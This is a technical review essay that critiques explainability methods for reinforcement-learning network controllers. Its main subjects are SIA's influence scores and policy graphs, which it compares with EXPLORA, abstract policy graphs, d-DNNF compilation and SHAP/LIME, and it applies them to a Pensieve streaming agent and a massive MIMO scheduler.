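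In EXPLORA, Fiandrino and colleagues represent each whole action, both blocks and schedulers, as a single node. In their worked example, the agent first gives the three slices 36, 3 and 11 blocks with one choice of schedulers. At the next step it keeps the blocks but changes the schedulers, so the software adds a second node. When the agent returns to its first action, the software adds the new measurements to the existing node. Because each node includes both parts of the action, an operator can sort the transitions by whether they changed only the blocks, only the schedulers, both or neither, and about half changed both.

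EXPLORA, however, stores the measurements separately. Each node has nine distributions, one for each of three measurements in each of three slices, so it doesn't record how often two slices had high buffers at the same time. Jabbari and colleagues argue that EXPLORA's graphs take up too much memory and cannot handle new actions, but the worked example shows that the graphs can at least record new actions. EXPLORA is not obviously slow. Building and analysing a graph took 2.3 seconds on average, or about 0.3 milliseconds per step for a full 30-minute run. This is close to SIA's time for a graph update, though the hardware may differ.

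In other graphs, each node is a whole state. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024) describes each state by hand-chosen predicates and uses counts to estimate the probability of each action in a state and of each next state given the action. Such a graph has a separate node for each of the four buffer combinations, so it preserves the controller's rule. However, each additional yes-or-no predicate can double the number of nodes.

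The abstract policy graphs of Topin and Veloso limit this growth by merging states that share an action and have similar expected returns. To decide whether to split a group on a yes-or-no feature f, they measure the feature's effect as

$$I_f = (q_0 - q_1)\sqrt{p_0\,p_1}$$

where $q_0$ and $q_1$ are the average expected returns in the group with the feature off and on, and $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the shares of the group in each condition. In the slicing example, the Hold group contains the states with two low buffers and with two high buffers. If their expected returns are 10 and 4, the effect of A's buffer is 6 × 0.5 = 3, and a threshold of 1 would separate them. If the two Shift states have equal returns, they stay together. The result is three nodes, each with a single definite action.

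The description of a node can still be incomplete. Topin and Veloso list the features behind a node's splits as the relevant ones and treat the agent as indifferent to the rest. The Shift node has no splits, so it has no relevant features, even though a change in either buffer would change the action. Such cases were rare in their tests on a simulated production task. With data on only 10 percent of the states, the method correctly classified features as important or unimportant more than 93 percent of the time. The graphs also stayed small, with the number of nodes growing more slowly than the number of features as the number of states rose from 32 to about a billion. The method needs yes-or-no features, a policy that always takes the same action in the same state, and an estimate of each state's expected return, so an operator would have to keep the critic after training.

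A third approach turns the log into a logical formula that software can query about any combination of variables. Wollenstein-Betech, Muise and colleagues did this in *Explainability of Intelligent Transportation Systems using Knowledge Compilation* (2020) for a neural network that controls traffic lights. They wrote each logged state and action as a clause, such as "A high and B low and Shift", and joined the clauses with "or". A compiler then rewrites the formula in a form called d-DNNF, in which the branches of an "and" share no variables and the branches of an "or" cannot be true together. Software can therefore count the cases that satisfy the formula by multiplying at each "and" and adding at each "or". According to *A Distributed Framework for Compiling and Reasoning with d-DNNF* (2026), counting is hard for formulas in general but takes linear time in this form, and fixing the value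 of a variable preserves the form.

For the slicing controller, the formula has four satisfying cases. Fixing A's buffer at High leaves two, one with Shift and one with Hold, so each action gets 50 percent, as in SIA's graph. But the operator can also fix B's buffer at High, which leaves only the case with Hold.

Wollenstein-Betech and colleagues report a real case of this kind. Their simplest controller receives one yes-or-no input for each of eight traffic movements, indicating whether a vehicle is waiting. They specified seven of the inputs, including one showing a vehicle waiting to go straight from the east, and left the eighth, for vehicles turning left from the east, unknown. Their method gave 50 percent for the east-west green light and 50 percent for the east-west left-turn light. They describe this as a 50 percent chance, but if the controller always takes the same action in the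 same state, as they assume, the split comes entirely from the missing input, and specifying it would determine the action. Their method also works on a controller with 56 yes-or-no inputs, which have about 72 quadrillion combinations.

Compiling a formula can be slow and happens offline, so the method doesn't suit a record that changes at every decision. Plain counting includes each distinct case once, however often it occurred, so the percentages are shares of the distinct logged situations and do not measure how often the controller takes an action. Discretization can also break the assumption of one action per state, because a single label may cover readings that lead to different actions.

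### Empty graphs, rare labels and old counts

The length of SIA's cold start depends on how often the controller acts. Collecting 10,000 decisions takes about 11 hours for a streaming controller that acts once per four-second chunk, but 42 minutes for one that acts every 250 milliseconds. Jabbari and colleagues suggest filling the graphs in advance from offline traces. This works if the traces come from the same policy under similar traffic. Otherwise the graphs start with the wrong action counts, or with labels whose percentile boundaries do not fit the live network.

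Rare labels stay sparse much longer, and SIA's probabilities do not reflect the uncertainty. If a label has occurred once, the action that followed has a probability of 100 percent. Even after three visits with the same action, the agent could still do something else up to 63 percent of the time, at 95 percent confidence and treating the visits as independent. After 100 such visits, that limit falls to 3 percent. Consecutive decisions often occur in nearly identical conditions, so the real uncertainty is larger. Displaying the number of visits beside each probability would let an operator recognize the weak estimates, which are likely to include those for sudden, unusual failures.

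Sparse records also affect the module that replaces actions. The published algorithm has no minimum number of visits and assigns an average reward of zero to an action with no record. So if rewards are usually positive, an alternative the agent has tried once can override an action it has never taken under that label.

Duttagupta and colleagues tested how the amount of data affects SymbXRL's version of this module by switching it on at the start of a test episode or after 25, 50 or 75 percent of it. Later starts produced smaller gains that varied less. The researchers attribute the lower variation to better replacements based on more data. But a module that runs for only a quarter of the episode also has less time to change the total reward in either direction, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having little data.

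Retraining creates a different problem because the old counts describe the previous policy. Suppose a label has 1,000 visits, and the agent chose 750 kilobits per second in 900 of them and 1,200 in the other 100. If the retrained agent always chooses 1,200 there, it has to visit the label more than 800 times before 1,200 becomes the majority action in the graph. Resetting the graphs removes the old counts but causes another cold start. Gradual forgetting also leaves less data. Multiplying all counts by 0.999 at each decision leaves the equivalent of about 1,000 records per graph, or 22 per label on average.

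Topin and Veloso handle old data by discarding each logged transition in which the current policy would act differently. SIA's counts do not preserve the original measurements, so an operator would also have to keep the raw log to do this. Filtering also leaves the fewest records where the policy has changed most. In the example, it would discard all 900 records of the old choice and keep only 100. Running the logged states through the new network would provide its current choices, but the resulting rewards and next states would still have to come from new experience.

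## Scoring which variable drove a decision

To explain why a streaming agent lowered the bitrate, SIA provides a separate set of action probabilities from the graph for each variable, such as throughput or buffer. Jabbari and colleagues combine these into an influence score for each variable at each decision, which they describe as the variable's contribution to the action. The formula measures something narrower, and in some simple cases it gives the highest score to a variable that is almost useless for predicting the action.

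### From counts to a score

The calculation has four steps. The software first looks up the current label of variable k, written $s_k$, and reads the stored share of visits in which the agent took each action a:

$$P_k(a \mid s_k) = \frac{\text{count}(a, s_k)}{\text{count}(s_k)}$$

Suppose throughput is High, and the agent kept its bitrate in 45 of 50 past visits to that label and lowered it in the other five. The action distribution for throughput is then (0.9, 0.1).

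Next, the software averages these distributions over all variables to get a baseline, where $|\mathcal{K}|$ is the number of variables:

$$P_\emptyset(a) = \frac{P_1(a \mid s_1) + P_2(a \mid s_2) + \dots + P_{|\mathcal{K}|}(a \mid s_{|\mathcal{K}|})}{|\mathcal{K}|}$$

The third step measures how far each variable's distribution is from the baseline, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

$$D_{KL}(P_k \,\|\, P_\emptyset) = \sum_a P_k(a \mid s_k)\,\ln\frac{P_k(a \mid s_k)}{P_\emptyset(a)}$$

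The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

Finally, the software multiplies the divergence by an alignment weight, which compares the agent's action $a_t$ with the most common action under the variable's label, $a_k^*$. For actions with a natural order, such as bitrates, the full score is

$$IS_k = D_{KL}(P_k \,\|\, P_\emptyset) \times \exp\left(-\frac{d(a_t, a_k^*)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

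where d is the distance between the two actions and σ sets the tolerance. The weight is 1 if the actions match, and it shrinks towards zero as they move apart.

The weight depends on how distance is measured. If d is in kilobits per second and σ is 500, a mismatch between 300 and 750 gives a weight of 0.67, while a mismatch between 2,850 and 4,300 gives 0.015, although both pairs are neighbours among Pensieve's six bitrates. Counting steps between bitrates would give both pairs the same weight. Jabbari and colleagues do not report which distance or σ they used.

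The weight also lowers the scores for unusual decisions, which operators are especially likely to want explained. If the agent picks an action far from the usual one under every current label, all the scores fall towards zero.

### Worked cases with two actions

Suppose an agent keeps its bitrate in half the decisions of a run and lowers it in the other half. Given the current label of either throughput or buffer, the probabilities of "keep" and "lower" are (0.9, 0.1). Each variable is a good predictor, since its label raises the probability of "keep" from 50 to 90 percent. But the baseline is also (0.9, 0.1), so both variables score zero.

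Now suppose the buffer's distribution is (0.51, 0.49), so its label is almost uninformative. The baseline becomes (0.705, 0.295), and if the agent keeps its bitrate, both alignment weights are 1. The scores are

$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.705} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.295} = 0.112$$

for throughput and

$$0.51\ln\frac{0.51}{0.705} + 0.49\ln\frac{0.49}{0.295} = 0.084$$

for the buffer. The uninformative variable gets three quarters of the informative variable's score. It also gets this score for pointing away from the agent's choice, because it gives "keep" a lower probability than the baseline does. A divergence is never negative, so the score does not distinguish a variable that favours the chosen action from one that weakens the case for it.

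Adding a third variable can reverse the ranking. If download time also has the distribution (0.9, 0.1), the baseline moves to (0.77, 0.23). Throughput and download time then score 0.057 each, and the buffer scores 0.160. The table compares these scores with the divergences from the agent's overall action shares, (0.5, 0.5).

| Variables and their distributions | Divergence from SIA's baseline | Divergence from overall action shares |
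|---|---|---|
| Throughput (0.9, 0.1) | 0 | 0.368 |
| Buffer (0.9, 0.1) | 0 | 0.368 |
| | | |
| Throughput (0.9, 0.1) | 0.112 | 0.368 |
| Buffer (0.51, 0.49) | 0.084 | 0.0002 |
| | | |
| Throughput (0.9, 0.1) | 0.057 | 0.368 |
| Download time (0.9, 0.1) | 0.057 | 0.368 |
| Buffer (0.51, 0.49) | 0.160 | 0.0002 |

The last case is realistic because several of the streaming agent's inputs are correlated, and correlated variables tend to have similar action distributions. These variables pull the baseline towards themselves and so lower each other's scores.

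The score measures how distinctive a variable's action record is among the variables at that moment, discounted if the agent did something else. It doesn't measure how well the variable predicts the action or test whether the variable caused it.

### A ceiling that depends on the number of variables

The baseline is an average that includes $P_k$ itself, so it can never be smaller than $P_k(a \mid s_k)/|\mathcal{K}|$. The ratio inside the logarithm is therefore at most $|\mathcal{K}|$, and

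$$D_{KL}(P_k \,\|\, P_\emptyset) \le \sum_a P_k(a \mid s_k)\ln|\mathcal{K}| = \ln|\mathcal{K}|$$

The alignment weight is at most 1, so the same limit applies to the influence score. The limit is 0.69 nats for two variables and 1.61 for five. A variable reaches it only if none of the actions recorded under its current label also appear under another variable's current label. With two variables, this happens when one has the distribution (1, 0) and the other has (0, 1). Scores are highest when the variables disagree. If five variables all indicate the same action with 99 percent probability, all five score zero.

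Without the alignment weights, the average of SIA's scores is exactly the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard quantity, in the version that weights all distributions equally. *Nonextensive Generalizations of the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2008) describes the Jensen-Shannon divergence as the expected divergence of a set of distributions from their mean, and *Resolving the Complexity of Some Fundamental Problems in Computational Social Choice* (2017) gives the equal-weight version. It measures disagreement within a group of distributions, which fits the worked cases.

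Because the limit depends on the number of variables, an operator can't compare raw scores between agents. A score of 0.6 is close to the maximum for an agent with two variables but well below it for an agent with ten. Dividing by $\ln|\mathcal{K}|$ would put the scores on a common scale from 0 to 1, although adding a redundant variable could still change the ranking.

### Reading a rise in the score

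Jabbari and colleagues demonstrate the score on the antenna scheduler. At step 9 of one run, the scheduler cut a user group's resources, and the amount of new data sent to the group fell. At step 11 this variable's label became VeryLow, its score rose to nearly 0.8, and the scheduler immediately gave the group more resources. The researchers call this a causal chain.

The score supports only the conclusion that, under VeryLow, the scheduler's past actions differed from the average across the other labels, while its latest action was close to the usual one. Something else that changed at the same time could have caused the increase. The inputs that Jabbari and colleagues list for this scheduler include the running total of data sent but not the change in that total, so the network may never have received the quantity with the high score.

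In their other demonstration, Jabbari and colleagues follow the reactive streaming agent through whole videos. For the first 80 percent of a video, the previous bitrate has the highest score, at about 0.3. In the last 20 percent, the score for the number of remaining chunks triples to about 0.45. They infer that the agent prioritizes smooth playback at first and quality at the end, when little time is left for a stall. They suggest that operators could provide stable bandwidth early in the video and bursts of high throughput towards the end.

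That strategy would make sense, but the timing of the shift may come from the labels. The number of remaining chunks falls steadily, so if the videos are equally long, its lowest fifth of values covers the last 20 percent of each video, and its category changes from Low to VeryLow at the 80 percent mark whatever the agent does. If the agent changed its behaviour at 90 percent, SIA would still group all decisions from the last fifth under VeryLow, and the score could jump at 80 percent. Plotting the chosen bitrates against the exact number of remaining chunks would show when the behaviour changes.

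### Mutual information over a whole run

For a global ranking of variables, SIA uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing a variable's label reduces uncertainty about the action, averaged over the run:

$$MI(k;a) = \sum_{s_k}\sum_a p(s_k,a)\,\ln\frac{p(s_k,a)}{p(s_k)\,p(a)}$$

Here $p(s_k,a)$ is the share of decisions with label $s_k$ and action $a$, while $p(s_k)$ and $p(a)$ are the overall shares of the label and the action. The result is zero if the action is statistically independent of the label. A variable can score highly even if its relationship to the action isn't linear, for example if the agent raises the bitrate at medium values and lowers it at both extremes.

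Rearranging the formula shows how it relates to the influence score:

$$MI(k;a) = \sum_{s_k} p(s_k)\,D_{KL}\big(P_k(\cdot \mid s_k)\,\|\,p\big)$$

Mutual information is the average divergence between the action distribution under each label and the agent's overall action shares. For example, if a variable has two equally common labels with action distributions (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), its mutual information is 0.368 nats. The influence score uses the same divergence but a different baseline. Jabbari and colleagues say their divergence measures how much a variable's state reduces uncertainty about the action. This would be true if the baseline were the overall action shares, as in the last column of the table.

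Changing the baseline would therefore give SIA a local score whose average over the run equals its global score. The software would need only one extra count per action. Redundant variables would each receive full credit instead of none. The score would still be a correlation, so a variable the network ignores could rank highly.

Mutual information considers one variable at a time, so both buffers in the earlier slicing example score zero, even though together they determine the action. It is also biased upwards in short logs. The bias for an unrelated variable is usually approximated as $(|\mathcal{S}_k|-1)(|\mathcal{A}|-1)/2N$ nats, where $|\mathcal{S}_k|$ is the number of labels, $|\mathcal{A}|$ the number of actions and N the number of independent decisions. With six bitrates and 1,000 decisions, a variable with 45 labels gets about 0.11 nats by chance, while one with 15 labels gets about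 0.035. Trend labels triple the label count, so they can make forecast variables look more important than they are. Shuffling the actions in the log and recalculating would show how much of a score is due to chance.

Even so, mutual information has a clearer meaning than the influence score, and Jabbari and colleagues have relied on it more. They used it to diagnose a misalignment between time steps in the streaming agent's inputs. The abstract of their later poster, *Interpreting Anticipatory Deep Reinforcement Learning for Proactive Mobile Network Control* (2026), lists mutual information and policy graphs as the poster's methods and doesn't mention the influence score.

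### How SHAP and LIME query the network

LIME and SHAP instead run the network on altered inputs. LIME creates many slightly changed versions of the current state, records the network's output for each, and fits a simple model to the results, giving more weight to versions close to the original. The simple model's coefficients are the scores.

SHAP is based on Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a joint payoff among players. The inputs are the players, and the network's output is the payoff. If v(C) is the expected output when only the inputs in set C are known, the contribution of input i is

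$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq F\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(C\cup\{i\}) - v(C)\big]$$

where F is the set of all n inputs. In other words, the method reveals the inputs one at a time, notes how much each one changes the expected output, and averages over every possible order. The contributions always add up to the difference between the actual output and the output expected when no inputs are known.

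Liessner, Dohmen and Wiering (2021), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Longitudinal Control*, applied SHAP to a simulated car with seven inputs and an action between −1 (full braking) and +1 (full acceleration). At one point on the route the car accelerated fully. The base value was 0.08 and the current speed limit contributed 1.45, so the other six inputs must have contributed about −0.53 in total, partly offsetting the speed limit's push towards acceleration. SIA's scores, by contrast, have no sign and do not sum to any quantity describing the action.

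### What exactly is the score attributing?

In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) worked out what SHAP scores mean in reinforcement learning, where several groups had already applied them. They distinguish an input's contribution to the agent's behaviour, to the outcome of that behaviour, and to a prediction of the outcome.

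In one example, a car follows road signs that show a direction and a distance. One sign reads "right, 10 miles" and the other "left, 2 miles", and the car obeys both. It passes each sign equally often, so without any information the probability of a right turn is 0.5. At the 10-mile sign, either the direction or the distance is enough to identify the sign and raise the probability to 1. Whichever input is added first contributes 0.5 and the other contributes nothing, so averaging over both orders gives each input 0.25. SIA would give both inputs zero, because both inputs and the baseline have the distribution (1, 0).

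The contributions to the outcome are different. The car earns −1 for each turn and +10 for reaching its destination. At the 10-mile sign, a left turn reaches the destination by an equally long route, so the direction and the distance contribute nothing to the return, although they determine the turn. At the 2-mile sign, a wrong turn takes the car off the map. Obeying the sign earns 9 and a random turn earns 4 on average, so each of the two inputs contributes half the difference, 2.5.

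Predictions estimate the return, and an input can contribute to that estimate whether or not it affects what the agent does. The expected return is 8 at the 10-mile sign and 9 at the 2-mile sign, an average of 8.5. Each input therefore contributes −0.25 at the 10-mile sign and +0.25 at the 2-mile sign.

Confusing these targets can lead to wrong conclusions. Beechey and colleagues point out that some earlier studies applied SHAP to the value function, which explains the agent's prediction of its return. They show the problem with an agent that plays noughts and crosses perfectly against a perfect opponent. Every game ends in a draw, so every square contributes zero to the prediction, even when the agent must block to stop the opponent from winning. The outcome scores correctly highlight the opponent's two squares in that position.

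The influence score covers only behaviour, so in streaming it would not reveal that an input might change the bitrate without changing viewing quality much. Jabbari and colleagues also don't specify which output of the streaming agent they gave to SHAP and LIME, such as the probability of the chosen bitrate or the bitrate itself. This makes differences between the three methods hard to interpret.

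Shapley values also depend on how the method fills in unknown inputs. Beechey and colleagues average over states that the policy actually visits and that match the known inputs. If the car's network used only the direction, the distance would still receive 0.25, because it identifies the sign equally well. The SHAP software draws the unknown inputs independently of the known ones, which would give 0.5 to the direction and zero to the distance. But this requires running the network on signs that never occur, such as "right, 2 miles". Beechey and colleagues prefer to avoid such states because they consider the network's response to them uninterpretable. For an operator who wants to know which inputs the network uses, independent sampling seems more suitable, provided that the artificial states are not too strange.

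Averaging Shapley values over a run doesn't give a global ranking of the inputs. Beechey and colleagues prove that when Shapley values explain behaviour, each input's average contribution to an action's probability is zero over the states the policy visits. In the road-sign example, the direction contributes +0.25 to a right turn at one sign and −0.25 at the other. A global ranking therefore needs absolute values or another measure, such as mutual information, which doesn't have this problem.

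### Where the speed comes from

SIA produces a local explanation in 0.65 milliseconds, 217 times faster than SHAP (141 milliseconds) and 245 times faster than LIME (159 milliseconds). Jabbari and colleagues timed SIA's components on the forecast-aware streaming agent.

| Component | Mean (ms) | Standard deviation (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Labeling the inputs | 0.099 | 0.009 |
| Updating the graphs | 0.265 | 0.055 |
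| Computing the influence scores | 0.280 | 0.030 |
| Checking for a better action (optional) | 0.330 | 0.040 |
| Global explanation | 0.610 | 0.080 |

The first three components make up the local explanation and take 0.644 milliseconds in total. SIA is fast because it reads stored counts and never runs the policy network. SHAP and LIME run the network many times for every explanation, so they can measure how it responds when the inputs change, which SIA's counts don't show.

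Jabbari and colleagues attribute SHAP's slowness to computation that grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Exact Shapley values do require this, but SHAP software usually samples a limited number of input sets. Pensieve's original state has 25 numbers, which form about 34 million sets. Running the network on all of them in 141 milliseconds would leave about four nanoseconds per run, so the SHAP timing must reflect sampling or some other shortcut. The paper doesn't give the SHAP variant, the number of samples or the hardware. Fewer samples would make SHAP faster but less accurate, so the factor of 200 depends partly on an unreported setting.

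The comparison also leaves out how often someone needs an explanation. SIA has to label and record every decision, which takes 0.364 milliseconds each time, while SHAP runs only on request. With one request per 1,000 decisions, SIA uses about 364 milliseconds of computing time and SHAP uses 141, although SIA still produces the explanation much sooner after the request.

Shapley values can also be fast to compute if most of the computation is done in advance. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) train one neural network to predict the policy's action probabilities when some inputs are hidden, and another to output the Shapley values directly. After training, an explanation takes a single pass through the second network. For three versions of the code-breaking game Mastermind, with 24 to 36 inputs, the two networks together needed about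 two million training updates, and this number did not grow with the size of the game.

This approach also has a cold start, since the explanation networks have to be trained, and they become outdated when the policy changes. Beechey and Şimşek tested whether they could update the explanations while the agent was still learning. When the policy changed quickly, errors rose sharply with one or two explanation updates per policy update, but stayed fairly low with ten or fifty. An operator who retrains an agent would also have to retrain the explanation networks, but unlike SIA's old counts, these networks can relearn from the new policy's outputs on stored states.

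### Do two peaks separate the present from the forecast?

Jabbari and colleagues claim that SIA, unlike SHAP and LIME, can distinguish decisions based on a variable's current level from decisions based on its forecast trend. They base this claim on how each method's scores are distributed. All three methods give similar distributions for variables without a time dimension, such as the previous bitrate. For variables with a time dimension, SIA's scores have two peaks, while SHAP's and LIME's have one. The researchers interpret one of SIA's peaks as decisions driven by the current level and the other as decisions driven by the trend.

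The formula does not separate the effect of the current level from that of the forecast. A label such as inc(throughput, High, Dropping) has one action distribution and one score, whichever part of the label matters. Two peaks can also appear when the agent ignores the forecast. Suppose it keeps its bitrate in 95 percent of decisions at VeryHigh throughput and in half of them at Medium, and the only other variable always has the distribution (0.5, 0.5). Throughput then scores 0.17 at VeryHigh, if the agent keeps its bitrate, and zero at Medium. A histogram of these scores has two peaks, both due to the current level.

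Rare labels could have a similar effect, because action probabilities estimated from one or two visits are usually extreme and produce large divergences. Adding trends divides the records among three times as many labels, so rare labels would affect forecast variables more than others. This could explain why the second peak appears only for variables with a time dimension.

The comparison with SHAP and LIME is also less favourable to SIA than it seems. Both methods can score each input value separately, and the forecast-aware agent receives three past, one current and four future values of bandwidth. Adding up the SHAP values of the four future inputs gives the forecast's contribution. The single peak arises because Jabbari and colleagues averaged over the time steps, which combines the present and the future. Correlations between the time steps would complicate the separate totals, but the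 totals could still be calculated.

SIA's counts could support a better test. Suppose the agent lowers its bitrate in 10 percent of all decisions at High throughput, but in 60 percent of those also labelled Dropping. The divergence between these two distributions is 0.75 nats, and because the current level is High in both, the difference is associated with the trend. Averaging this divergence over all labels gives the mutual information between trend and action, given the current level. This would still measure only correlation, since the buffer might also tend to be low when throughput is forecast to drop.

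Establishing the claim requires decisions with known causes. Researchers could write a simple controller that lowers the bitrate only when current throughput is low or the forecast is falling, and log the reason each time. If the claim is right, the two peaks should match the two logged reasons, and a second controller that ignores the forecast should produce only one peak. For a trained network, researchers could replace the forecast with a flat line at the current level, leave the other inputs unchanged, and run the network again. The action should change often for decisions in the supposed trend peak and rarely for those in the other peak.

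*To trust or not to trust an explanation* (Amparore et al., 2021) already uses checks of this kind to test LIME and SHAP. It tests them partly by using an explanation to decide how to change the input, then checking whether the output changes as expected. It also tests whether a method gives the same explanation when run twice on the same input. SIA would pass that test with frozen graphs, but in a live system its scores for the same state change as the counts grow.

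Beechey and Şimşek checked their approximations against exact Shapley values in a small version of Mastermind with eight inputs and 53 states, where the mean squared error fell below 0.01. Jabbari and colleagues had no exact values to check against and compared SIA's scores only with those of SHAP and LIME, so a difference between the methods doesn't show which one is right.

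## What the graphs uncovered in network controllers, and what the repairs prove

Jabbari and colleagues offer more practical evidence for SIA. They used it to diagnose a streaming agent and the antenna scheduler, then redesigned the streaming agent. They also let SIA override decisions by the scheduler and the slicing agent. Rewards rose in all three cases. SIA may have found real flaws, but the gains could also have come from other changes made with the repair, or from a table of past rewards unrelated to how the network decides.

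### Streaming with and without a forecast

Jabbari and colleagues trained two versions of Pensieve. The reactive version receives only past and present measurements, while the proactive version also receives a bandwidth forecast for the next four steps from PatchTST, a neural network for time series. They drew a policy graph for each version using 3G bandwidth traces from commutes.

| | Reactive agent | Proactive agent |
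|---|---|---|
| Most common bitrate (kilobits per second) | 750, 43% of the time | 1,200, over 58% of the time |
| Time at the top bitrate, 4,300 | 2.84% | 11.01% |
| Chance of staying at 2,850 for the next chunk | 62.5% | 80.65% |
| Bitrate used to rebuild the buffer | 750 | 300 |

If an agent's probability p of staying at a bitrate is the same at every chunk, it stays for 1/(1 − p) chunks on average. At 2,850 kilobits per second, that is 2.7 chunks (about 11 seconds of video) for the reactive agent and 5.2 chunks (about 21 seconds) for the proactive one.

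These differences are large, but the proactive agent's average bitrate was only 1.8 percent higher and its reward 1.7 percent higher. If the graphs and the averages come from the same sessions, the reactive agent must often have used high bitrates too. The proactive agent's shares imply an average of at least 1,262 kilobits per second. To come within 1.8 percent of that, the reactive agent must have averaged at least 1,470 in the decisions where it chose neither 750 nor 4,300.

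Jabbari and colleagues attribute the new habits to the forecast, but two trained networks can also differ by chance. Meng and colleagues found that the published Pensieve model almost never chose the bitrates of 1,200 or 2,850 kilobits per second. To rule out network conditions as the reason, they ran it on simulated links with fixed bandwidth. On a link of 3,000 kilobits per second, the right choice is always 2,850, and three simpler algorithms settled on it. Pensieve chose it 0.4 percent of the time and otherwise switched between 1,850 and 4,300. They suspect that training keeps reinforcing the first few bitrates that earn decent rewards and abandons the others.

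A preference for 1,200 over 750 could therefore reflect one training run. The p-value for the reward difference, below 0.01, doesn't rule this out if it comes from comparing the same two networks on many traces. Training several copies of each version would show whether the forecast causes the habits. In their later poster, Jabbari and colleagues report a 3 percent higher average reward on 5G traces for a Pensieve agent with throughput forecasts. That makes a small benefit from forecasts more plausible but doesn't show what caused these particular habits.

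### The throughput reading from two chunks ago

The next finding comes from mutual information, SIA's global score, which Jabbari and colleagues computed separately for every time step in the proactive agent's inputs. Bandwidth and throughput are each given as eight numbers, but the eight positions refer to different times, where 0 is the current step.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
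|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 | +4 |
| Throughput | −7 | −6 | −5 | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

The association with the action was strongest at +1 and +2 for bandwidth and at −2 for throughput, although more recent throughput readings were available. Jabbari and colleagues conclude that the agent learned from the bandwidth input which positions are useful and wrongly applied this to throughput. Their explanation is consistent with +2 and −2 both being in position 6. But a network needs some mechanism for transferring what it learns from one input to another, such as weights that process both, and the paper doesn't identify one.

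The same peak can arise in a network that ignores throughput. Suppose the network acts only on the bandwidth forecast, the forecaster smooths its data by averaging the last five readings, and throughput closely follows bandwidth. The middle reading, at −2, correlates most strongly with the average because readings close together in time are similar. If the correlation between neighbouring readings is 0.8 and falls by the same factor with each further step, the middle reading's correlations with all five readings (including itself) add up to 3.88, compared with 3.36 for the newest. Mutual information would therefore peak at −2 even though changing the throughput input would never change the action.

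An experiment on the trained network could distinguish between the two explanations. Researchers could replace the throughput reading at −2 with one from another session, keep the other inputs fixed, and count how often the bitrate changes, then do the same with the reading at 0. If the diagnosis is right, replacing the older reading should change the bitrate more often.

### A redesign with several changes at once

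Jabbari and colleagues tested the diagnosis by building a new agent. It receives seven past values, one current value and four forecast values for bandwidth, throughput and download delay, so each input position always refers to the same time. Its average bitrate was 9.0 percent higher than the reactive agent's, and its reward was 3.4 percent higher. Compared with the proactive agent, which the redesign was meant to fix, its bitrate was 7.1 percent higher (1.090/1.018) and its reward 1.7 percent higher (1.034/1.017).

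Alignment was only one of the changes. The new agent also gets forecasts of throughput and delay, which the old one lacked, and four more past values of bandwidth. A small network that predicts all three variables together replaced PatchTST as the forecaster. Any of these changes could have raised the reward, and so could random variation between training runs. The result shows that the new agent performs better, but it gives little support to the claim that misaligned positions had impaired the old agent's decisions.

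A fairer test would align the inputs without adding information. The throughput input could hold three past values, the current value and then four copies of it, so that its positions match those of the bandwidth input. The forecaster and the bandwidth input would stay the same. If misalignment was the problem, an agent retrained on these inputs should recover much of the gain.

The gap between the bitrate gain and the reward gain also deserves attention. In the simplest version of Pensieve's reward, the average reward is U − P, where U is the average bitrate in megabits per second and P is the average penalty for stalls and changes in quality. Taking both percentages as changes in these averages, the redesigned agent's penalty P′ satisfies

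$$1.09U - P' = 1.034(U - P), \quad\text{so}\quad P' = 1.034P + 0.056U$$

With U = 1.2 and P = 0.2, for example, the penalty rises from 0.20 to 0.27. The added penalty for stalls and switches offset more than half of the redesigned agent's gain in bitrate. The same calculation for the proactive agent gives a penalty of 0.205, almost unchanged. Viewers who dislike interruptions more than the reward function's weights imply might prefer the version before the redesign.

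Meng and colleagues redesigned the same agent in a cleaner experiment. Their decision tree, built to imitate Pensieve, split first on the bitrate of the previous chunk. They took this as a sign that the input was important and connected it directly to the network's output layer, which does not enlarge the set of policies the network can represent. They then retrained the old and new designs on the same data. The new design achieved 5.1 percent higher viewing quality on test data and needed 550,000 fewer training epochs to match the old one. The designs differed only in that connection, so it very likely caused the gain. It is less certain that the tree identified the right input, because a direct connection from the buffer level might have helped just as much.

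### A scheduler that seems to prefer the lower reward

The antenna scheduler comes from *A Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Resource Scheduler for Massive MIMO Networks* (An, Segarra and colleagues, 2023). A base station with many antennas can serve several users at once on the same frequency, but users with similar channels interfere with each other. A grouping algorithm therefore picks a user at random and adds every user whose channel correlation with all current members is below 0.5. The remaining users form further groups. The scheduler selects which users to serve based on each user's group label, best achievable rate and total data sent so far.

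The reward is an equal mix of efficiency and fairness:

$$R = 0.5\,\gamma + 0.5\,J, \qquad J = \frac{(f_1 + \dots + f_L)^2}{L\,(f_1^2 + \dots + f_L^2)}$$

Here γ is the combined data rate of the scheduled users (scaled to between 0 and 1), $f_i$ is the total data sent to user i, and L is the number of users. J is Jain's fairness index, which equals 1 when all totals are equal.

In SIA's policy graph for this scheduler, the most common action gives Group 0 all the resources and earns an average reward of 0.73, while giving Group 0 only 85 percent earns 0.80. Jabbari and colleagues found this surprising, since serving other groups at the same time should cause interference. They attribute it to the fairness term, which uses running totals and soon stops responding to individual decisions.

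The arithmetic supports that point. Suppose seven users have each received 10 units of data and one gets 10 more. J falls from 1 to 0.914, which lowers the reward by 0.043. If they have each received 1,000 units, the same extra 10 lowers J by about 0.00001. An and colleagues also measured fairness of 0.996 in one test with seven clients, so the index does approach its maximum in practice.

But a saturated fairness term doesn't explain a preference for interference. With J at 1, the two average rewards correspond to γ values of 0.46 and 0.60. An and colleagues compute γ from each user's signal strength relative to noise and interference, so interference already lowers it. An agent that maximized this reward would avoid combinations whose interference outweighs the benefit of serving more users.

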